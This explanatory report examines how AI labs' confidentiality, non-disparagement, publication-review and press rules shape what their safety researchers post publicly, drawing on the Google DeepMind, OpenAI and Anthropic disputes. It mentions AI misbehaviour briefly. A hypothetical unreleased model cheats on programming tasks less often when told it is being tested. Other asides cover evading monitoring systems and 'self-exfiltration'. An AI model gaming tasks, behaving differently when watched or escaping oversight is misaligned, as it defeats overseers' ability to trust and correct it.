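# How AI companies' review and confidentiality rules limit what their safety staff publish in their own names

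## What stands between a lab researcher and a public post

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that train the most capable AI models (labs) employ people to make those models safe. Some of these safety staff work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous capabilities, write safety policy, or prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Many of them also publish forum posts, comments, tweets and blog entries in their own names. These personal posts are not company statements, but the employer's contracts and review rules still affect them, as do the author's worries about colleagues and managers.

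A good deal of alignment research appears first, or only, on three websites, so limits on public posts matter more than they would in most sciences, where the work that counts appears in journals. LessWrong is a public discussion forum on reasoning where AI risk has become a main subject. The Alignment Forum, which LessWrong's team launched in 2018 and runs on the same database, is a stricter site for established alignment researchers. Researchers use X, formerly Twitter, to announce results and argue about them in short messages.

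The Alignment Forum's founders meant it to do the job of a journal. In the site's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they argue that immediate publication and reader ratings suit a young field better than journals and conferences. By 2021, according to the FAQ, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. Between 50 and 100 members, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI, could post without the forum's own review. People who survey the field treat online posts as part of its literature. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third of a yearly series, the compilers went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter.

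Lab employees are some of the best-informed people writing on the forum, because they can run experiments on models that outsiders cannot access and they see new models before the public does. As a rule of thumb, the forum's FAQ suggests posting anything one would bring up with a colleague in one's lab. But company employees are often not allowed to share those things with anyone else.

### Five limits

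A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose the company's non-public information, such as results, plans, the existence of an unreleased model, or what somebody said in a meeting. It does not cover opinions, as long as stating them does not reveal any of that information.

A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, so an employee who has signed one can break it without revealing a secret. The clause may also still apply after the employee leaves. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain were protesting a lifelong clause in November 2026.

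Both of these are contract terms, and a company could in principle go to court over them. Publication review is an internal procedure, which managers can tighten or waive. Before a paper or post is released, someone at the company checks it for secrets, hazards and accuracy, and sometimes for its likely effect on the company's reputation. The reviewer may refuse publication, ask for changes or hold the work for a long time. In a fast-moving field, a delay of some months may do about as much damage as a refusal.

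The communications team handles press and public image, and decides whether a particular researcher may give an interview or appear on a podcast. This differs from publication review, which assesses a text.

Self-censorship means holding back a statement that no rule forbids, for fear of the consequences. The most severe consequence is dismissal, but a researcher may also fear a manager's irritation, coldness from the colleagues who build the models, or fewer invitations to the meetings where decisions are made.

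### One draft, three parts

A hypothetical post shows how different limits apply to different material. A researcher on a lab's alignment team drafts a post for LessWrong in three parts. In the first, she reports an experiment on one of the company's unreleased models, which cheated on a set of programming tasks in 12 runs out of 100, but in only 3 when it was told in the instructions that this was a test. In the second, she argues that the company released its previous model too early, before her team had finished checking it for the same behaviour. In the third, she calls on governments to agree an international halt to the training of more capable systems.

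| Limit | Unpublished result | Criticism of the release | Call for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Covers it | Covers the inside facts in it | Does not reach it |
| Non-disparagement clause | Perhaps, if the result embarrasses the company | Covers it, if she has signed such a clause | Only if the wording faults her employer |
| Publication review | Covers it | Depends on how the company treats opinion | Depends on how the company treats opinion |
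| Communications-team permission | Only if she takes it to the press or a podcast | Only if she takes it to the press or a podcast | Only if she takes it to the press or a podcast |
| Self-censorship | Possible | Likely | Possibly the only limit at work |

She cannot post the result without approval because it comes from company work on an unreleased model. Other remarks are harder to classify. Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, illustrates the "gray areas" in its public code of conduct with an employee whose friend wants help with a website's search ranking. Sharing tips that already appear in public articles is unlikely to be a problem, but sharing tips that are not publicly known definitely is. By that test, she may discuss cheating in released models as freely as anyone who has read the published papers, but she may not add that the next model does it too. Even a vague remark that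 she has grown more worried over the past month could be awkward, because readers who know where she works will guess at the reason.

The criticism includes an inside fact, that the checks were unfinished on release day, which confidentiality covers. She could leave it out and rely on dates and test results that the company has published. Confidentiality would then no longer apply, but a non-disparagement clause still would, because it restricts criticism even when the facts are public. If she has signed no such clause, she would still have to go through whatever review the company requires for opinion pieces and be willing to risk publishing.

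A researcher's call for governments to stop the AI race reveals no secrets and presents no research. Quite possibly no written rule covers it, provided she leaves out her employer and readers don't think she is speaking for the company. She may still delete it, perhaps because she expects the people training the next model to read it as an accusation, or senior managers to decide that the safety team causes bad press and listen to it less. No procedure can settle that worry, because a reviewer who clears the post for release can hardly promise that nobody will hold it against her.

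If she keeps all three parts in one document, the whole draft has to go through review because it contains the result. The reviewers will then also read the criticism and the call for a halt, which they might otherwise never have seen. She could instead split the draft, posting the call for a halt that same evening and letting the result go through review and come out later as a paper. But that would weaken the call for a halt, because in her draft the experiment was the reason for thinking the release premature, and the premature release was the reason for wanting governments to step in. Published separately, the call is one more opinion from someone who may seem to have no particular evidence for it.

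### Why a company checks at all

Most of the reasons for review would be familiar at any large technology firm. Google says in its code of conduct that early leaks to the press or competitors can spoil a product launch, remove a competitive advantage and cost the company money in other ways. The company also holds partners' information under non-disclosure agreements, so an employee who publishes it breaches a partner's confidence. In a lab, trade secrets are closely tied to the research. A safety paper has to describe how its authors trained the model so that readers can interpret the result, but that description may also be useful to competitors.

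Another concern is misuse, because a safety research finding often doubles as instructions for it. A post showing that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of cheating also shows how to evade it, and a future model might well be trained on that post. A careful author can often describe the weakness without including a working example, but deciding what to omit takes judgement, and a second reader helps. Review also serves security, since details of internal systems, or of who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are useful to a thief even when they seem dull to the author.

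Readers may also mistake an employee's view for the company's. Google tells its staff not to give the impression, online or elsewhere, that they speak for the company unless it has authorised them to. Staff usually add a disclaimer to explain whom they speak for and, sometimes, who saw the text before publication. This takes little effort and is mostly adequate on a forum, where readers see the whole post, but it works less well when a newspaper runs the story under a headline that names the company.

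These reasons largely justify a check on the first part of the invented draft, but they are much weaker for the second. Once the researcher has removed the inside facts from her criticism, it reveals no trade secret and creates no hazard, and a disclaimer makes clear that the view is her own. The company's only remaining reason to object is its reputation. That is a real interest, which employers in every industry protect, but here it can conflict with the public's interest in hearing from the people who know the models best.

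### Papers, comments, tweets and podcasts

How closely a company reviews a text depends about as much on its form as on its content. A paper usually gets the most scrutiny because it carries the names of the company and several employees, and because it takes weeks to write, so a review adds little delay. A long forum post that reports new experiments differs from a paper only in layout, so a company has the same reasons to check it.

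A researcher may answer a question in the comments within minutes. No department could read every such reply beforehand, so the researcher has to apply the rules from memory. A tweet usually gets no more checking than a comment, but it can reach far more people, and a screenshot of it leaves out the disclaimer in the author's profile.

A company can't review spoken answers in advance, so before a podcast or interview it has to decide whether it trusts the speaker. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has described this permission as something a person can lose. Under Google's code, employees should check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement on the company's behalf. The code limits what they can post on social media but mentions no such sign-off. As a result, a researcher might write in a comment thread that she would welcome a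 halt and hardly anyone at the company would notice, but if she said the same thing on a popular podcast, she could lose permission to give interviews for some time.

### What an outsider can and cannot know

This is the usual pattern, but some of the exact rules are in documents that the public cannot read. Google's published code of conduct refers employees to two further policies before they make any external communication, the Employee Communications Policy and the Communications and Disclosure Policy, but reproduces neither. Those policies are the most likely to determine whether a LessWrong comment needs anyone's approval. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) likewise refers staff to employee handbooks for the behaviour expected of them, but does not include the handbooks.

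That policy is an exception, because most labs had not published their whistleblowing policies by the summer of 2025. These policies set out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, and companies have a fairly strong reason to publish them, since doing so reassures employees and the public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that kept theirs private. OpenAI had published its own only after revelations about its restrictive non-disparagement terms. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the campaign's appeal on LessWrong, listed five companies out of six as not having published theirs. One company, which The Information did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic's policy was still awaiting release when Transformer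 published *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* If labs hesitate to show outsiders even these policies, it is not surprising that their rules on blog posts are hard to find, though this link is an inference.

In any case, a whistleblowing policy is a poor guide to what an employee may post. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's expanded version the most comprehensive among the leading companies. If the invented researcher works under this policy and believes that the unfinished checks put the public at risk, OpenAI promises that she may take her concern to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling the company first. But the policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union adds that the law there may protect a public disclosure only in limited circumstances,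 such as when earlier reports led to no action in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The policy therefore gives her a fairly clear path to a regulator, but for a LessWrong post it only prohibits leaks and leaves open what else she may write.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps from other sources. Contracts become public when employees object to them, disclaimers sometimes reveal that a colleague or reviewer saw a post first, and a few staff members have described their experience of the rules. But each of these descriptions comes from one person at one company, usually someone who felt free enough to write it. Passages cut before publication are much harder to recover. If the invented post appears with its experiment but without its criticism, a reader cannot tell whether a reviewer removed the criticism, the author left it out because of her contract, or she decided it was wrong.

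## What contracts and company statements say

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that researchers at Google DeepMind in London wanted a non-disparagement clause removed from their contracts. The newspaper had read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). The clause bars staff from criticising Google in public, even after they leave, and the contract set no end date for the ban (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026). Many staff signed it as a condition of employment, according to Wilkins in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). The number of people it binds is not public (Radar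 Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

The clause is separate from the staff's confidentiality duties, which would remain if Google deleted the clause. Some coverage, including The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, nonetheless calls it a non-disclosure agreement.

The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who did not work on safety. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently. According to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she stopped work the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, and formally resigned on 20 October. She objected mostly to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, but her resignation letter also called the race to deploy agentic AI (systems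 that carry out tasks on their own) "a terrible idea", which is close to what some safety staff believe.

Liguori then gave interviews despite the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that being sued by one of the most valuable companies in the world was a different kind of risk. After she spoke out, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar terms, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). Some of them seem to have worked under the ban without thinking about it, so it is hard to say how much the clause kept employees from saying before October.

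One of the Post's interviewees said dozens of employees joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal platform. Spider's Web reports that some criticised the clause openly and others posted emoji alluding to Orwell's *1984*. They want Google to amend the contracts that existing staff have signed.

A Google executive told UK staff that it will not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company, and Google has dropped the post-employment part from contracts for new hires. A spokesperson said Google has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, and the company points to its internal channels for raising concerns.

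Both concessions are about people who have left. Google removed only the words that extended the ban beyond employment, so a new recruit presumably still may not criticise the company while working there, and neither may anyone on an old contract. Nothing has changed for a current researcher with a draft blog post, whom the company could discipline or dismiss without having to sue.

Former staff are better off than they were, though how much better depends on how far they can rely on the executive's statement. International Business Times describes it as an account of what Google does (it "does not enforce" the restriction), while Breese describes it as a promise about what Google will do. New management can change a practice. English law sometimes holds a company to a promise that other people have relied on, but a former engineer would have to argue this in court against Alphabet's lawyers.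 Deleting the clause would make that unnecessary, and Google would lose very little if it really does not intend to enforce it.

The internal channels also have limits, at least by Liguori's account. A senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, at a team meeting. She then began sharing news articles about it internally, and those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaching a policy on aggressive language, she told Breese. This is one person's experience with a contentious subject, and a report about a model's safety tests might well face fewer restrictions.

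It is unclear whether a British court would enforce the clause. One of the anonymous employees said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Companies often copy such terms from one contract template to the next, so intimidation may not be the motive, but it is still the effect. A researcher deciding whether to post something has to consider the cost of a lawsuit she would probably win, and many people would rather drop the post. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, wrote on X the day after Liguori resigned that these contracts made staff scared to speak out about AI safety and military uses. So far the public evidence for that fear is his remark, Liguori's account and the two anonymous interviews.

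### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier, with more money at stake. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

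The power to cancel equity gave OpenAI a much stronger hold than an ordinary non-disparagement clause does. To enforce an ordinary clause, a company has to sue a former employee, prove the breach and put up with the publicity. If the company can cancel equity instead, the former employee is the one who has to sue. The sums were also large. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing and wrote on LessWrong that the equity he expected to give up made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

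The secrecy did separate damage by hiding why people stayed silent. If a well-known safety researcher left OpenAI and said nothing about it, readers could not tell whether he was content or bound by a contract he was not allowed to disclose.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that were hard to reconcile with his account, including incorporation papers with Altman's signature that gave the company power over former employees' equity. The documents also showed that OpenAI had pressed people to sign within days.

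Before the end of May, OpenAI wrote to former employees telling them it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their existing obligations, except where the obligation was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. People tend to get mutual clauses by negotiating, so the exception probably covers a small group in which senior leavers are over-represented. These senior leavers, whose criticism would carry the most weight, may still be bound.

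OpenAI went further than Google has so far. It told former staff in writing that the obligation had ended, while Google has left the old wording in force but said it will not act on it.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

The OpenAI story led people to ask about other labs. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he knew this from private information he could not share.

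Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied to him there a few days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, which people sign in return for a payment when they leave, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since the start of June. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people who had signed could mention them.

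Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, disputed that last point. He had worked at Anthropic earlier in his career and signed one of these agreements, which he wrote had quite explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or its terms. Habryka said the same of the agreements he had seen. Nanda allowed that McCandlish might not have known. Nobody in the exchange produced the text, but Nanda's account is the better evidence of the terms because he was describing an agreement he had signed.

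Nanda also asked why the promise covered only safety. A former employee might want to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff, but could have trouble showing that this was a safety concern. Anthropic then released Nanda from the whole agreement. It is less clear what happened to people who never asked.

In October 2024 Anthropic put part of the promise into its published Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models grow more capable. The policy says that the company will not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with such a clause, the clause must allow people to raise safety concerns and must not be secret. This is one of the few published statements by a lab that deal with public criticism, since most such policies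 deal with reports to managers or regulators. The commitment does not cover confidentiality, and Anthropic can revise it.

### The vetting of DeepMind's papers

Companies can also hold back research through internal review. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. They said the company had introduced a tougher vetting process with more layers of approval and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad compared with rivals.

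One current employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper that found Gemini less capable or less safe than its competitors, and another on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like a hostile act. The first example is more troubling for safety research, since the public would want to see such a comparison and it reveals no trade secrets. But the only source for it is that one unnamed employee. Somebody close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws and publishes them after giving the affected firm time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said it remained committed to research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

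Seven people described the same process, so the claim that it became stricter is fairly credible. The reasons for refusing particular papers are harder to establish, because a rejected author and a reviewer may honestly disagree about whether a paper was embarrassing or just weak.

The Financial Times describes the vetting and the six-month delay as applying to papers, and its report does not show that either applies to what a DeepMind researcher writes on LessWrong or X. DeepMind might well review a long forum post with new experiments on Gemini in a similar way, but nothing in the report suggests that it checked comments at all.

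### Does whistleblower law protect a public post?

The law may override a contract's ban on criticism. How far it does so depends on where the researcher works, what she reveals and whom she tells. Suppose the researcher in the invented example believes the unfinished checks put people in danger and wants to say so on a blog.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models to adopt any rule or contract that stops certain employees from reporting certain dangers, or to retaliate against those who report them. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most safety testers but not, for example, an engineer working on power grids. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken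 the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

The Act also lists the people she may tell: the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over her at the company, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Journalists and the public are not on the list, so the Act protects her if she sends her account of the unfinished checks to the Attorney General, but not if she posts it on LessWrong.

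British law gives staff a little more freedom to speak. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or the concealment of any of these, as long as she reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest. A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure, which is probably the main reason to doubt that Google could enforce its clause in full. The clause would still cover other criticism, and most criticism of an employer is not a protected disclosure.

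The law protects workers most readily when they tell their employer, somewhat less readily when they tell an official regulator, and least readily when they publish. To be protected when she publishes, a worker must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in going public. Usually she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up if she did. The law relaxes some of these conditions when the failure is exceptionally serious. A London researcher who reported the unfinished checks to her managers, waited, and got no answer might therefore be protected if she published a careful blog post, but she would find out for certain only at an employment tribunal, some time after losing her job.

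A tribunal may have to consider whether an engineer's protests inside Google DeepMind count as whistleblowing. BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, a summary by a group that tracks companies' human rights records, describes a claim by an engineer who protested against Google's work for the Israeli government. He had left flyers around the London offices and emailed colleagues about Google's decision in 2025 to drop a pledge on weapons and surveillance. He argues that this was whistleblowing and that Google dismissed him unfairly, whereas Google concluded that he had resigned. Google DeepMind disputes his account. Because his case concerns messages to colleagues, a win would reveal little about how a tribunal would treat a public post.

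These laws protect opinion least. They cover people who disclose information about wrongdoing or danger, and a post arguing that governments should halt the AI race may contain no such information. Criticism of a release may also go unprotected if it relies only on test results the company has already published.

The British government plans to restrict such clauses where they stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responds to it. The proposals would apply to non-disparagement terms as well as ordinary confidentiality clauses, according to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026), a law firm's briefing from April. A DeepMind employee could then speak about a manager who harassed her, whatever her contract said, but the change would not help her if she wanted to say that Google had released a model too soon.

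## What staff say the rules do to their own writing

The best evidence of what researchers leave out of their posts is what current and former staff have written about their own experience, because a contract shows only what a lab may forbid. Few have written about it, and their accounts differ a good deal. In each case, it matters whether the writer still worked for the company.

### A resignation partly over publication review

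Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving the company after more than six years. He gave publication review as one of his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which he published with a few days left as an employee. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output was reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some constraints were reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him they had "become too much".

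Brundage helped write the rules, so his complaint is harder to dismiss than one from an author with a single rejected paper. But his complaint is about how much he could publish, and he doesn't describe a paper that OpenAI refused or a criticism that a reviewer cut. The rules may also have restricted him more than most safety staff, since a paper on regulation is more likely to affect the company's legal and political interests than a paper on the inner workings of a model. He thought that policy research was more often better done outside a lab than safety or security research was.

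He gave other reasons too, and said he could not easily rank them. He wanted to be less biased about OpenAI and to be seen as independent. A looser review policy would not have helped with one problem he described, which is that people often dismiss a warning that AI is advancing quickly as hype when it comes from someone in the industry.

He also wrote bluntly in the post that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Evidently an employee could publish this while still at the company, though with only a few days left he had little to fear from an annoyed manager. OpenAI had also dropped its threat to departing employees' equity five months earlier, so he was freer to speak than someone resigning that spring.

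### How a researcher keeps permission to give interviews

Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, described the rules on interviews in a 2025 LessWrong discussion about whether safety staff should publicly call for a halt to the AI race. He offered his account as a guess about how large companies generally behave and did not quote any Google policy, but the guess is informed because he gives interviews himself.

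In Nanda's view, a company lets employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts as long as it trusts them to be careful. It worries about a headline saying that one of its safety researchers has said something alarming. The researcher can believe it, as long as he doesn't say it in that role. Nanda called this a repeated game, because someone who causes trouble once won't get permission the next time.

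Communications teams also often require the right to edit podcast recordings, he wrote. Even if a researcher is willing to cause trouble once, the remark may never air, and listeners can't tell where the recording was cut. The podcast's makers have a reason to cooperate, because they want to interview other people from the same lab later.

Researchers also adjust their wording. Nanda gave the example of "self-exfiltration", which is harder to turn into a hostile headline than a phrase about an AI escaping the data centre. Specialists understand the term, but a member of the public could easily miss the point. Nanda also said that what people can say had changed a lot, and that he and his colleagues could now say a fair amount about the dangers being real.

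Nanda thought that if a researcher told a popular podcast she would prefer the whole industry to stop, she would probably lose her permission, perhaps after a warning, but not her job. He thought she might be fired only if she kept going on prominent podcasts against instructions and making inflammatory statements that brought the company bad press. Even then, he was not confident she would be fired, partly because firing people is difficult in Europe.

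He thought an unauthorised interview mattered much more than a provocative tweet, even one that went viral. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that an interview needs permission in advance, so giving one without it defies the company, whereas a tweet may break no instruction. He added that there was a good chance nobody at the company would notice something said on an obscure blog or podcast.

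Nanda said this affects his own interviews, and few serving employees have warned the public as plainly not to take theirs at face value. He said that when the subject isn't purely technical, he is careful with the more provocative parts, says only things that are true and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He thought audiences should assume that anyone from a large company who speaks to the public is holding something back. He was rather sad that people might take his recent interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast for his full opinion and draw the wrong conclusions.

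He did not take the restrictions as a sign that DeepMind was unsafe. He pointed out that the people who grant permission are there to protect the company's image, and nobody has asked them to judge whether a danger is important enough to make public. More senior people could make that judgement, but they are very busy. A refusal may therefore come from ordinary caution, without any senior person having considered the matter. Interviews also involve only a small fraction of safety staff, most of whom have no public profile.

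Nanda worried more that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers if some of them caused bad press. When another commenter asked how likely this was, he replied that it had surely happened to some extent already, after waves of safety staff left OpenAI. He had in mind leaders who would prefer their employees to keep quiet, and said he did not mean serious retaliation. He and Nate Soares, who wants a global halt, argued at length about whether staff should accept these limits at all.

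### Fear and bluntness in the same discussion

Another commenter, a former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. In hindsight, the commenter often saw nothing concrete that seemed worth fearing. Even when they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, they were scared of making people angry enough to fire them.

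This is probably the clearest description of self-censorship that a former lab employee has given. The commenter barely minded the prospect of dismissal but feared it anyway, so a promise not to dismiss anyone might not have helped much. The commenter thought that worry about public relations spreads by imitation, because hardly anyone acts on their own view of what is dangerous to say and they all watch what everyone else avoids. If so, staff could avoid a subject that no manager would have minded them discussing. But the commenter had since come to believe that staff should speak openly, and may remember the fear as less reasonable than it seemed at the time.

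An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable had a very different experience. In the same discussion, this person called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and said that a moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. They wrote that they already talked about their views fairly freely in public and that lab staff in general were too guarded. They also wrote that they regularly said such things inside Anthropic without much social penalty, but did not expect the same to hold at other labs. That describes how colleagues react in conversation, so it is weaker evidence about public posts. Colleagues might also take such criticism better from someone who builds the models than from a safety researcher who seems to be judging their work.

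OpenAI staff also joined in. One repeated that it seemed really bad to race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone knew how to make it safe. A colleague who opposed a ban or pause still supported him in speaking his mind, and said labs needed a culture in which employees felt free to do so. They posted in public, where their colleagues could see, at the same company where the former employee had been afraid. Temperament and seniority may explain as much of the difference as company policy does.

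A year later, an Anthropic researcher said something similar to a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said he left partly because the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The company was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

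Many people read Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated marketing. The suspicion of marketing is a problem for any employee who wants to warn the public, because even criticism of the company can then be taken as promoting it. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself called for slower development a few days after the post. Hubinger had spoken first, but his view on the need for alarm was close to his employer's, so his case is little evidence of what would happen to an employee whose view was not.

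### What a disclaimer tells the reader

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* between the two jobs. Near the top, he says that he shared the post with Anthropic's communications staff and Open Philanthropy before publishing it, but that he speaks only for himself.

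A reader learns from Carlsmith's disclaimer that the company saw the text before the public did and that it has not adopted his views. The reader can't tell whether the communications staff asked for changes, whether Carlsmith accepted any, or whether he had to show them the post or did so as a courtesy.

Carlsmith describes the terms he agreed with Anthropic before starting. He needs the company's approval for writing specifically about his work there, such as the document setting out how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that the communications team hasn't approved what he says. He also intends to keep that team informally updated about what he plans to write on AI.

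So Carlsmith would need approval for a post about Claude's character, but not for an essay on whether governments should halt AI development. The effect of the informal updates is harder to assess. Nobody can veto such an essay under these terms, but someone who hears about it in advance can still say they would rather he didn't publish it. Carlsmith acknowledges that informal and social pressure can distort what people write. He says that if he finds he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

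In the post, Carlsmith says he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world. He doesn't endorse everything it has done, and he thinks he might push harder for regulation than it does. The communications staff saw at least some version of these comments, and they were still published. But he was an established writer who negotiated before he took the job, and a junior recruit might not get the same terms or think to ask for them.

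In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, research scientist Alex Turner explains that he never quotes anyone's private words without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. He tells readers that they can't check these descriptions and should weigh them accordingly, and admits that he had to leave out material that would have supported his case. His readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it is, which Carlsmith's line doesn't tell them. But Turner was applying his own rule, and he mentions no company reviewer.

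Sometimes the company issues the disclaimer. In 2022, Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind who also held an honorary university post in Australia, wrote a journal paper with Oxford researchers. The paper argued that AI could wipe out humanity. DeepMind then distanced itself from it, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. When a researcher has two affiliations, readers might credit the work to the more famous one.

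Short posts on X often leave it unclear whether an employee is speaking for the company. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that he would probably press a magic button for a coordinated global slowdown. Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, replied with a meme. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk, complained that this left everyone guessing whether DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, really speaks for the company on coordinating a pause. A line in Krier's profile saying that his views are his own would not have settled the question, because the meme was about the subject he works on.

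### Why researchers left DeepMind in 2026

Several safety researchers left DeepMind in 2026 and then criticised the industry in public, but little in their own statements suggests that limits on speech drove them out. Turner left because Google signed its classified AI contract with the Pentagon, and in a very long essay he never cites restrictions on his writing as a reason. He avoided talking to journalists throughout his campaign against the deal, even off the record, but he presents this as his own choice, made because he wanted to change the company from inside and be fair to the executives he was lobbying.

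Turner also describes a good deal of open dissent. In a DeepMind discussion channel, he urged the company to stand with Anthropic, which was resisting the Pentagon's terms, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately about a petition. About 250 people signed it. Eighteen DeepMind staff, including Turner, also signed a public court brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor.

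Andreas Kirsch was still a research scientist at DeepMind when Turner's essay came out. According to Turner, Kirsch had reached the same conclusion in his own essay, *Trust is not Governance*, about relying on trust in Google's leaders. Kirsch also wrote in October that contracts made staff scared to speak out. He had published criticism while employed, which suggests that this fear does not silence everybody.

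Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had worked on AGI safety and alignment, left DeepMind in July 2026. On 14 September he wrote on X that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. He called for coordination to end the "manic race between AI companies" and for development at a pace society could handle. Reuters quotes nothing from him about limits on his speech, and Google did not respond to the agency's out-of-hours request for comment. Josh Engels, who had also recently left DeepMind's AGI safety team, gave a similar warning of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

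Chughtai's quoted remarks blame the race and don't single out Google, so they probably wouldn't have breached a non-disparagement clause like the one DeepMind's London staff protested against in November. He may have chosen his words with a contract in mind, or he may think the race is the problem.

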